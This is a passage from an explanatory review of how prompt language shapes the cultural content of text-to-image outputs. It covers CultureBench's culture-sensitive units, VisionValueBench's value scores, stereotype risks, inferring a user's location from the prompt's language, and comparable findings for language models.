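The models' poor understanding of the prompts probably lowers some of the scores. The team also used ImageReward, a model that predicts how much people would like a picture as a response to its prompt. Stable Diffusion XL scored worst, at −1.82, compared with −0.11 for AltDiffusion. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored second worst, at −1.01, even though its pictures were the easiest to match to a culture. Some of those pictures may have had the right national look without showing what the prompt described, as happened with older models in Hebrew.

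### Adding the name of the culture

When prompts in the local language also named the culture, AltDiffusion's score rose from 23.05 to 44.39 and PEA-Diffusion's from 21.65 to 35.62. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models have learned what the culture looks like but don't use this information unless the prompt calls for it.

The increase is good evidence that the models have some of this knowledge. Its size is less certain, because some of the paired captions differ in more than the name of the culture. One Ukrainian caption names the bandura, a national instrument, but its noun-only version says "traditional zither". An Italian caption about spiral pasta becomes "una ciotola di noodles fumanti", a bowl of steaming noodles. Italians mostly use the English word "noodles" for Asian dishes, so a picture of ramen would fit this prompt, but CultureVQA would count it as wrong because it doesn't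 look Italian.

Even when the prompt named the culture, more than half of AltDiffusion's pictures were not recognised as intended. Errors by the judging models are probably not the main reason. In a check on real photographs, CultureVQA was right 91.57% of the time and thirty experts averaged 94.18%. But that task was easier than the benchmark because it involved choosing the matching photograph out of four.

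### Finding the culture-sensitive neurons

Shi and colleagues then looked for the place in the text encoder where the name of a culture takes effect. They began with attention, the mechanism that lets the vector for one token draw on others. For each layer l, they measured the average attention between the words for the culture and the noun, which they call CA, and compared the paired prompts:

ΔCA(l) = average of [CA(culture named, l) − CA(noun-only, l)]

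The difference peaked at layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion. The paper doesn't explain how to calculate the second term when the prompt contains no words for a culture.

They next trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention features from that layer. This is a small network that re-expresses its input through a large set of units, here 4,096, of which only a few are active at a time. The "neurons" in the paper are these units, not parts of the original text encoder. Each unit gets a score:

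score = share of samples in which it is active × its average strength when active

A unit that is active in 80% of the samples with an average strength of 2 scores 1.6. The team selected the few units that scored far above the rest for prompts naming a culture, then dropped any that also responded strongly to the noun-only prompts. In the six cultures they plot for each model, the highest peaks belong to different units.

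To test whether these units matter, the team switched them off while the model processed prompts that named the culture. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen units.

| Model | All units on | Culture-sensitive units off | Random units off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEA-Diffusion | 35.62 | 7.65 | 33.04 |
| AltDiffusion | 44.54 | 12.04 | 42.45 |

The large drops show that the selected units affect whether the picture looks like the named culture. But PEA-Diffusion's score fell to 7.65, far below its score of 21.65 when the prompt didn't name a culture. If the units carried only the meaning of a phrase such as "Chinese-style", switching them off should have brought the score back to roughly 21.65. They may also carry cultural information from the noun or from the prompt's language. Or switching them off may damage the picture so badly that nobody could tell which culture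 it shows. The paper gives no quality scores for these pictures, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

The random units are also a weak comparison, because most units in a sparse autoencoder are inactive for any given prompt and switching off an inactive unit changes nothing. A stricter test would switch off units that are as active as the culture-related ones but respond to something else.

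In an experiment that worked in the opposite direction, the team kept the English prompt and seed fixed and activated the units for one culture at a time. The images for "a tall building" and "a traditional clothing" then showed recognisably different national styles. These are only example pictures, but they support the idea that the models already encode the styles.

### Two ways to strengthen the effect

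The first remedy does not require training the image model. It multiplies the activity of the chosen culture's units by 1 + λ, with λ set to 6 in the main experiment. For the second remedy, the team added a small trainable module to the culture-sensitive layer and left everything else unchanged. They trained the module to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between generated pictures and CultureBench's photographs.

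The table compares both remedies with naming the culture in the prompt. It gives differences between the published scores because the paper reports the first gain for PEA-Diffusion as 12.32 in one place and 12.26 in another.

| Model | Noun-only | Amplified units | Trained module | Culture named in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEA-Diffusion | 21.65 | 33.91 (+12.26) | 36.63 (+14.98) | 35.62 (+13.97) |
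| AltDiffusion | 23.05 | 30.06 (+7.01) | 32.66 (+9.61) | 44.39 (+21.34) |

Applying the same changes at random moved the scores by less than three points, so the choice of units and layer matters. But adding a few words to the prompt worked better than either remedy for AltDiffusion, and about as well for PEA-Diffusion.

The team also tested both methods on 100 captions from outside CultureBench. The trained module raised PEA-Diffusion's score from 15 to 35 and AltDiffusion's from 15 to 32. Amplification raised the scores only to 22 and 20, and with 100 captions, gains that small could easily be due to chance.

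Amplification also requires choosing which culture's units to boost. Shi and colleagues use a fixed mapping from languages to regions. Their supplement says the dataset covers Latin America and French-speaking parts of Africa, but the answer list in their user study offers only Spain, Portugal and France for Spanish, Portuguese and French. A Spanish prompt that produced a recognisably Mexican house might therefore count as a failure.

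### Does the test reward stereotypes?

A picture scores well on CultureVQA when a model can name the culture it shows, and clichés make that easy. One of the noun-only prompts asks for a metal box. If the prompt is in Japanese, a box decorated with Mount Fuji and cherry blossom would probably count as correct. A plain box like those sold in any Japanese hardware shop would probably be "unrecognisable" and count as wrong. An image model could get a perfect score only by adding national markers to every object, although most real objects don't have them.

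Shi and colleagues define cultural consistency as the presence of cues that suit the context and appear roughly as often as they do in reality. Experts reviewed the photographs and removed those that conveyed stereotypes. They also identified regional styles and ethnic or indigenous traditions within each broad culture, to avoid treating it as uniform. Annotators kept only cultural cues that met the definition and treated the others as stereotypes.

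These steps control which photographs and captions enter CultureBench. They should help the trained module, which learns from the photographs, but they do little to control what the amplifier adds. CultureVQA tests only which culture a generated picture shows, so it doesn't check for stereotypes either. The paper reports that as λ increases, pictures move towards the "prototypical features of the target culture", a phrase that could equally describe a stereotype or an accurate local style.

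The human evaluation has the same gap, because the fifty experts in cultural studies were not asked whether a picture was a cliché. They rated how well each picture fitted the named culture, and they preferred the modified models, which scored 77.6 against 60.4 for the best alternative. One could check for clichés by comparing how often a motif such as cherry blossom appears in the generated pictures and in ordinary photographs of the same objects from that country.

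### Values in neutral scenes

Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, VisionValueBench, tests whether pictures of ordinary situations favour particular social values, which are less visible than architecture or clothing. It uses six dimensions from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, including power distance (the extent to which people accept unequal authority) and individualism versus collectivism.

The team started with 2,953 questions from an existing test of language models' values. They had a language model turn each question into a scene that leaves the answer open, such as "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom". A picture of this scene could show students waiting for permission to speak, or a teacher leaning in to listen to one of them. After removing 180 scenes whose wording already favoured a value, the team selected 160 for each dimension, 960 in total.

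The researchers tested three commercial systems (Nano Banana 2, GPT-Image-2 and MAI-Image-2.6-Flash) and three open models (HiDream-O1, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4). All six received prompts in English and Chinese. Only the commercial systems also received Hindi and Thai prompts, because the open models followed those less reliably. Some prompts set the scene in a particular country.

Three vision-language models looked for evidence of each value in a picture and then checked one another's suggestions. A picture counted as supporting a value if at least two of the three accepted some evidence for it. The score for a dimension with opposite values A and B is

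S = (A only − B only) / (A only + B only + both)

Each term is a number of pictures, excluding those that support neither value. If 15 out of 100 pictures show only acceptance of unequal authority, 75 show only equal standing and 10 show both, the power distance score is (15 − 75)/100 = −0.60.

When the prompt named no country, switching from English to Chinese changed no dimension's score by more than 0.09 on average across the six systems. The score kept the same sign in all 36 combinations of system and dimension. Hindi and Thai gave similar results in the commercial systems. Moving the scene from the United States to China had a larger effect, raising power distance by about 0.3 and lowering individualism by about 0.2, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese. In one example from Nano Banana 2, a guest and a higher-status host talk face to face when the scene is set in the United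 States, while in the scene set in China, the guest bows slightly and offers the host something with both hands.

The difference between the effects of language and country is smaller than these averages suggest. Across the 36 combinations, the median change was 0.075 when the country changed in English prompts and 0.072 when the language changed. The country's influence is concentrated in power distance and individualism. Nine of the 36 changes between countries were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but none of the changes from English to Chinese were. With one picture per prompt and at most 160 pictures for each score, chance alone could plausibly produce differences of around 0.07.

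The judging method is also likely to miss subtle changes. Five reviewers checked 20 pictures, and the automatic method agreed with their majority on about 80% of judgements. But it found only 52 of the 97 cases in which the reviewers saw support for a value. The results are good evidence against a large effect of language on these values, but the method could have missed a small one.

### A change that the value scores can't detect

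VisionValueBench does not measure ethnicity or dress. The judging models are instructed never to count nationality, ethnicity, gender or cultural markers alone as evidence for a value. One scene shows a family setting the rules for their home. If the English prompt produced a White family in an American suburb and the Chinese prompt produced a Chinese family in a Shanghai flat, the power distance score would be the same as long as the parents listened to their children in both.

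Lyu and colleagues describe the English and Chinese pictures of this scene as highly similar in composition and content. This suggests that the surroundings didn't change much either, but this is one scene of 960, and they didn't count anyone's apparent ethnicity.

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports that whether the prompt was in English or Chinese significantly affected the emotions in generated pictures, though not in a simple direction. A weak effect on Hofstede's values therefore doesn't imply a weak effect on the rest of the scene.

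### Why the results differ

Three models appear in both CultureBench and the study by Holtermann and colleagues, so the choice of models probably does not explain why the results differ. A negative SoS score means the prompt's language outweighed the named identity.

| Model | Mean SoS score | CultureVQA score, noun-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | −0.048 | 9.36 |
| FLUX.1-dev | negative | 14.83 |
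| AltDiffusion | 0.05 | 23.05 |

Stable Diffusion XL followed the prompt's language more than the named identity, yet its pictures were the hardest to match to the language's culture. AltDiffusion showed the reverse. The two findings are compatible because the SoS score doesn't require a recognisable culture, so the language can strongly affect a picture without making it look typical of the country.

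This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two studies also used different subjects and languages, and CultureBench's neutral prompts don't name an identity.

Two studies show directly that the choice of measure affects the results. On the same pictures from CulText2I, GPT-4 identified the intended culture far more often than BLIP-2 did. VisionValueBench judged the same pictures by its main method and by an alternative limited to the evidence that models had predicted from the written scene, before any picture existed. For most systems, the two methods produced different results on whether the pictures show a need for certainty or a tolerance of ambiguity.

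The effect of prompt language also depends on the model. In Klassert and colleagues' study, switching from English to German greatly increased the share of White faces in Stable Diffusion 3 but barely changed it in DALL-E 3. In both CultureBench and VisionValueBench, adding explicit wording about culture to otherwise similar prompts also changed the results.

It is less clear how much the subject of the image matters. CultureBench contains many objects, such as jars, figurines and bowls of food, while Holtermann and colleagues mainly requested people. The homoglyph experiments suggest that the subject can matter, but no study has compared people and objects using fully translated neutral prompts and the same measure. Holtermann and colleagues also requested houses, but those prompts all named an identity, so they were not neutral.

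The amount of detail in the prompt may also matter. "A silver enamel carved storage jar" leaves the model fewer choices than "a person", and VisionValueBench's scenes specify who is present and what they are doing. The homoglyph paper notes that foreign letters had less influence in longer prompts, but it doesn't measure this systematically. Researchers could test the effect of detail by adding it in stages to the same neutral prompt in two languages.

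Prompt rewriting may also help explain the weak effect in VisionValueBench, because all six systems in its main comparison process the prompt in some way before generating an image. Translating every prompt into English would hide the original language from the image model, but *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* found that commercial services don't always do this.

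Lyu and colleagues already have some of the data needed to test this. They ran HiDream-O1 and FLUX.2-dev in English and Chinese, with and without their prompt rewriters. The rewriters clearly affected the values, raising HiDream-O1's score for avoiding uncertainty from −0.357 to 0.182 when every picture counted towards every dimension. But the team published only the overall effect of rewriting, not whether switching languages mattered more without rewriting.

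The newest systems may understand more languages, so that the meaning of the prompt determines more of the picture, but this is also conjecture. If better understanding were enough, the effect on ethnicity should be small in these systems too, and VisionValueBench can't show whether it is. Each of the six systems drew nearly all of the 960 scenes from both English and Chinese prompts. Comparing the apparent ethnicity, clothing and surroundings in each pair of pictures could help settle the question.

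## Faithful localization or a spurious correlation

When Finnish prompts produce snowy forests, the model may be sensibly filling in a setting that the user left out, or it may be reproducing a correlation in its training data that has nothing to do with what the user wants. Telling the two apart requires some idea of what the picture should show, and researchers disagree about that.

### Three standards for the same picture

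Shi and colleagues want images to reflect the culture associated with the prompt's language. They reason that words carry cultural associations and treat the matter as one of fairness, citing the United Nations' principles of inclusiveness and universality. The best argument for their view is that no picture of a kitchen is culturally neutral. If everyone gets an American-looking kitchen by default, a user in Bangkok has to add words that a user in Chicago never needs. They want cultural cues to suit the context and appear about as often as in real life, however, rather than national symbols everywhere.

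Friedrich and colleagues assume that the same request should give similar results in every language. This is easy to defend for gender, since writing in Italian rather than English doesn't indicate that someone wants fewer female pilots. Their norm of equal shares for men and women is a separate choice, and they advise users of their benchmark to consider which distribution suits the application.

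A service could meet both standards for much of what a picture shows. Given an Italian prompt for a pilot, it could draw an Italian airport and still make the pilot a woman half the time. The standards conflict over ethnicity, which neither study measures. Most people in pictures from Finnish prompts would be White if the pictures should reflect Finland, but they would be as varied as the people in pictures from English prompts if language should make no difference.

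Holtermann and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on the prompt. An image of the president's house may reasonably vary with the prompt's language, but an image of a medieval knight should not. They want future systems to adapt to the type of prompt, which is hard because most requests fall between these two examples. One way to sort requests is to ask whether their meaning depends on the speaker. "The president" refers to a different person in each country, so a model can't draw the president's house without guessing a country. "A wedding" doesn't refer to any particular country, but a picture of one still has to follow some tradition.

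*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* deliberately sets no standard for what a good picture of Finland or Egypt contains. Its researchers think the people whose cultures appear in the pictures should help decide that.

These positions differ on details that the prompt leaves open, and none of them justifies a model drawing Finland when the prompt says Germany.

### Language as evidence about the user

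People leave out what they take for granted. Someone in Helsinki who wants a picture of a kitchen is unlikely to write "in Finland", and a human illustrator who knew where the request came from would probably use that knowledge. A model usually knows less about the user, but the prompt's language is some evidence of where they are. The strength of that evidence depends on who uses the service:

share of a language's prompts from one country = prompts from that country in the language / all prompts in the language

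The table applies this to Spanish, using invented numbers. A count of Spanish speakers by country would be a poor substitute for real usage data, because it doesn't show who uses the service or which language they choose.

| Where the user is | All neutral prompts | Neutral prompts in Spanish | Share of Spanish prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 75 | 60 | 30% |
| United States | 800 | 24 | 12% |
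| Colombia | 30 | 24 | 12% |
| Spain | 25 | 20 | 10% |
| Argentina | 25 | 20 | 10% |
| Thirteen other countries (equal shares) | 65 | 52 | 26% |

If the language is unknown, a prompt has a 75 in 1,020 chance (about 7%) of coming from Mexico and a 78% chance of coming from the United States. If the prompt is in Spanish, the chance rises to 30% for Mexico and falls to 12% for the United States, so a model that ignored the language would lose useful information.

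Suppose the service then generates 100 pictures of a street from Spanish prompts. If the locations matched the users' countries, about 30 streets would be in Mexico, 12 each in Colombia and the United States, 10 each in Spain and Argentina, and 26 elsewhere. The Mexican streets would also vary as real ones do, with office blocks, parked cars and people in jeans.

Folkloric pictures depart from this spread because they concentrate on one country and show something unusual even there. Suppose that 1% of ordinary street photographs from Mexico include a sombrero and that photographs from the other countries include none. With Mexico's share at 30%, sombreros should appear in 0.30 × 0.01, or 0.3%, of the pictures from Spanish prompts. If they appear in 40 of the 100 pictures, they are more than 130 times as common as expected.

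A model that matches the spread by picking a country at random in proportion to the table gets the country right for only about 14% of users (the sum of the squared shares), compared with 30% if it always draws Mexico. A model trained to maximize correct guesses would therefore learn to draw Mexico every time, even though 70% of users are elsewhere. Offering four pictures set in four of the most likely countries would include the right one 64% of the time.

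Whether to guess at all also depends on what is at stake. If a correct guess brings a benefit *b*, a wrong one does harm *c*, and the guess is right with probability *p*, then guessing is worthwhile when

b / c > (1 − p) / p

For Mexico, *p* is 0.30, so the benefit has to be at least 2.3 times the harm. If 90% of Finnish prompts came from Finland, a benefit of just over a ninth of the harm would be enough. A wrong guess about the style of a kitchen probably does little harm, but a wrong guess about someone's ethnicity can be insulting.

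The training data is a poor guide to how often a model should depict each region for a given prompt language. Basu and colleagues found that LAION's Spanish captions name places in Europe more often than places on any other continent, although most Spanish speakers live in the Americas. A model that reproduced those proportions would set too many of its pictures in Europe for most Spanish-speaking users.

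### Whom the guess gets wrong

Many languages do not correspond to a single country. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* pairs Arabic with five places, from Morocco to Saudi Arabia. It also pairs French with Cameroon and Morocco, where people use French widely in education, media and administration. A French-speaking user in Cameroon does not benefit from a picture of a Parisian street. The wrong location can also be politically offensive, for example if a Russian-speaking Ukrainian receives pictures of Moscow.

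A prompt's language is even weaker evidence of the user's ancestry than of their location. Somali families in Finland may well write prompts in Finnish, so even a correct guess that the user is in Finland doesn't justify drawing only White people. A Turkish speaker in Berlin might want a Turkish family in a German street, which a single cultural label can't describe. A model that treats language, country and ethnicity as one thing will repeatedly produce the wrong images for these users.

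Other people write in a language for reasons unrelated to where they live. Friedrich and colleagues note that differences between languages pose a particular risk to non-native speakers, who may not know that their choice of language affects the picture. A student of Japanese may write prompts in Japanese for practice. A company that translates a safety manual into nine languages may need the same illustrations in every version.

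A model's quality also affects which language people use for prompts. If an image generator handles Hindi badly, many Hindi speakers will switch to English, and English prompts will then come from a wider range of places. The link between language and location can therefore change with each new model.

One reply to these objections is that users can name a country when they want local detail, but with commercial prompt revisers, doing so often brings in clichés too. A user who wants an ordinary Mexican kitchen may therefore have no easy way to ask for it. This is a good argument for subtle localization by default, provided the model can avoid the same clichés.

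English raises a different objection to calling this faithful localization. Linguists call a category unmarked when it is the default and needs no label. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* applies this idea to culture and finds that American settings are closest to the systems' default. If Hindi prompts produce Indian scenes while English prompts produce supposedly neutral ones, the English scenes still have an American setting, but nobody counts that as localization. Using language as the cue also disadvantages the many people in India who write in English, because it steers the model away from their own surroundings.

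### What people in ten countries expected

Evidence about what users want is scarce. In the most relevant study, *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) asked people in ten countries to rate generated pictures of greetings, family life, religion, etiquette and special dates. The raters were born and mostly raised in the country shown. The study covered 983 prompts and 3,637 pictures from FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Imagen 3 and GPT-Image, with three raters for each picture.

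The team distinguished what a prompt states from what people familiar with the culture would expect. If a prompt describes a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, for example, raters may expect a priest and a sacred fire even though it mentions neither. Raters gave less than full marks for matching the prompt in 44% of ratings. They attributed 49% of these lower scores, or about 22% of all ratings, at least partly to an unstated expectation.

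These results support part of the case for localization, because people clearly expect a picture to include things the prompt doesn't mention. But the study's prompts name the culture, as in "Iranian family praying together at home", so the study can't show whether someone who asks for "a family at home" in Persian expects the family to look Iranian.

The strength of these expectations varied by country. Raters in Japan and Iran mostly commented that pictures lacked things the prompt had not mentioned, such as rituals, clothing or local settings. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the comments were about mismatches with the prompt's words. A single rule for how strongly pictures should follow local expectations might therefore suit some countries better than others.

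Raters also objected to stereotypes, which they flagged in 10% to 16% of pictures depending on the model. These flags correlated only weakly with a picture's overall score (−0.21), compared with 0.68 for how well the picture matched the prompt. Raters may have minded missing details more than clichés, but the two correlations aren't quite comparable, because a flag that applies to few pictures can't correlate strongly with a score that varies across all of them.

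Each rater also saw only one picture per prompt from each model. Nayak and colleagues point out that this makes stereotypes hard to identify, because they may only become visible across many pictures. If fifty out of fifty pictures showed a woman in a sari, that would suggest a stereotype, but a rater who saw only one of them would find it unremarkable. Raters agreed little on how well pictures matched the prompt, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement, so people from one country evidently don't share a single idea of what it should look like.

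Raters complained that the Canadian pictures lacked demographic diversity and Indigenous people, which illustrates the problem for minorities. Local users may want a picture that reflects their country and still reject a model's narrow version of it.

A more direct study would show people neutral prompts in their own language, with pictures that range from generic to strongly local. It should include migrants, minorities and second-language speakers, and ask separately about the setting and the people. None of the user studies described here does this. In Shi and colleagues' study, the experts either judged pictures against a culture they had been told about or guessed which culture a picture showed, and neither task measures what a user would want from a neutral prompt.

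### The same choice in language models

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) found that language models often fail to localize their answers, although Shi and colleagues say that they already do and that image models lag behind. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", but it correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

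They measured this difference with questions about names, cities and other cultural knowledge, in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Their measure is

gap = P(local answer, English question plus "I live in …") − P(local answer, translated question alone)

P is the probability that the model chooses the answer that fits the country. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, with a drop from 35 points in the smaller of two Gemma 2 models to 22 in the larger. The measure changes the language and the stated country at once, so part of the gap may come from a model's weaker command of Bengali.

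Localization is also easier to justify for some of these questions than for most image prompts. One question is which name is common "here", George or Sergey. To answer it, a model has to guess where the user is, which the prompt "a photo of a man" does not require. Veselovsky and colleagues themselves describe language as a noisy proxy for culture.

Stating the country had the side effect of making one model's stories more alike. The team asked for 30 versions of each of 24 short stories and compared them with one another. When the prompt named a country, the average similarity rose from 0.333 to 0.359 in Gemma 2 27B, while the change for GPT-4o was too small to be clear. A language model acting as judge also rated the stories as more stereotypical. Explicit context can therefore make text more local and less varied, much as naming a country does in image prompts.

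Veselovsky and colleagues avoided some of this by changing the model's internal state. They averaged its internal vectors separately for prompts with and without cultural context, then added the difference while the model answered. The answers became more local, stayed as varied as before and were less stereotypical. The method resembles Shi and colleagues' amplification of culture-sensitive units. The result suggests that localization doesn't have to produce clichés, though someone still has to decide which culture to add.

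*Location Not Found* (2026) takes a similar approach, with questions that leave the country unstated and a control that names it. It also identifies questions that have the same answer in the United States and another country, since these can't show which country a model's answer refers to. Image studies need a similar step. A boiled egg looks much the same in Lima and Lagos, so a picture of one provides little evidence about localization.

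A system can also decline to guess. When no country was stated, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. An image service could ask the user where the scene takes place, at least when the answer would change the picture a lot.

### Five tests

The five tests below combine designs and results from this literature. They are not a published protocol, and no one has validated them as a set. They compare the results expected from a sensible guess about the user with those expected from a spurious correlation.

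| Test | A sensible guess | A spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cue yield to an explicit instruction? | It disappears when the prompt names another place | It persists |
| Does the model respond to characters without meaning? | Much less than to a full sentence | Strongly, even to one letter |
| Do the frequencies match reality? | Local markers are about as common as in ordinary photographs | Markers are far too common |
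| Does the cue cost prompt content? | It changes only what the prompt left open | It replaces what the user requested |
| Does English follow the same rule? | English prompts also reflect where their users live | English counts as having no culture |

If a model uses the prompt's language only to guess an unstated setting, the language should matter little once the prompt states one. Many of the models that Holtermann and colleagues tested failed this test, producing pictures that resembled others from the same language more than others of the named identity. AltDiffusion mostly passed. Stating gender was also effective, as explicitly feminine nouns produced almost only women in every language. In VisionValueBench, naming China or the United States had similar effects whether the prompt was in English or Chinese.

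This test works best when the prompt determines the detail being tested. A Finnish prompt for "a person in Kenya" rules out a Finnish forest, but one for "a German person" doesn't, because Germans visit Finland. Comparing images from the Kenya prompt with images from its English equivalent would show how much snow the language adds.

Responses to meaningless characters are weaker evidence of a spurious correlation than they might seem. A stray Korean letter in an English sentence may come from a Korean keyboard, so it is a real clue to the user's location. But it is a much weaker clue than a whole Korean sentence, so it should affect the picture much less. The older models fail this standard, because one Korean letter made most of the people in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures look Korean to the judging model. Optimized gibberish could also evoke a country as reliably as its name in several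 languages. These results count against these models, but they don't show that every response to a full sentence is equally unjustified.

Comparing how often features appear in generated pictures with how often they appear in reality is the most direct test of Shi and colleagues' standard, but nobody has done it properly for translated neutral prompts. It requires many pictures per prompt and a collection of ordinary photographs from the places where users live. It is easier to detect that a model shows a feature too often than that it never shows it. In the Spanish example, a model that correctly showed sombreros in 0.3% of its pictures would show none in about 74% of sets of 100, and those sets would look the same as sets from a model that never drew them. If a model showed them in 40% of its pictures, the excess would be obvious from a single set.

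The existing figures are hard to interpret without such a collection. Saris appear in about a sixth of AltDiffusion's pictures from Hindi prompts. That share is far too high when the prompts name other nationalities, but it might be reasonable for pictures of people in India.

A model can guess a user's country correctly and still associate the wrong pictures with it. For prompts that named Egypt, revisers typically added words such as "pyramid", "sphinx" and "hieroglyph". A system that correctly inferred that a user was in Cairo could therefore still show them ancient monuments instead of their own city. Fixing this would take better knowledge of modern Egypt rather than better inference.

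A model can also encode the real proportions without reproducing them in its output. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compares language models' answers to direct questions about gender with the content they generate. The generated content shifted towards men in Hindi, Yoruba, Swahili and American English. The shift was smaller when the request was in English and named the country than when it was in the local language. If image models behave similarly, developers can't rely on English prompts that name a country to test how the models respond to prompts in other languages.

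The easiest failure to recognize is an image that omits what the prompt asked for. Given a Punjabi prompt about a swan, Stable Diffusion drew three men in turbans, replacing the subject rather than localizing it. DALL-E 3 mostly avoided this, since it usually changed only the surroundings.

Localization doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. When Shi and colleagues amplified the culture-sensitive units in PEA-Diffusion, its CLIPScore rose from 0.253 to 0.291 and its ImageReward score from −0.65 to 0.33, which suggests that the pictures matched their prompts at least as well as before.

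But CLIP may itself favour cultural markers. In an earlier version of the nationality study, Alsudais used DALL-E 3 to generate pictures of people from 208 countries cooking or playing football. In one of the two scenarios, pictures with traditional clothing had significantly higher CLIP scores than those without. A higher score after amplification could therefore partly reflect more traditional clothing or decoration. Raters who don't know which version they are looking at should check whether the requested objects are still there.

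The comparison with English exposes a double standard that the other tests can miss. If language is evidence of location, English prompts should produce scenes from India, Nigeria, Britain and other countries as well as the United States, in proportion to how many of the prompts' writers live in each. Evidence on how image models respond to English prompts by default suggests that they often don't produce this mix.

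Veselovsky and colleagues found that adding "I live in the United States" to an English question made language models more likely to choose the American answer. English alone therefore didn't fully act as an American cue, perhaps because people use it all over the world. Image researchers could test for the same effect by comparing neutral English prompts with versions that name the United States, Britain, India or Nigeria.
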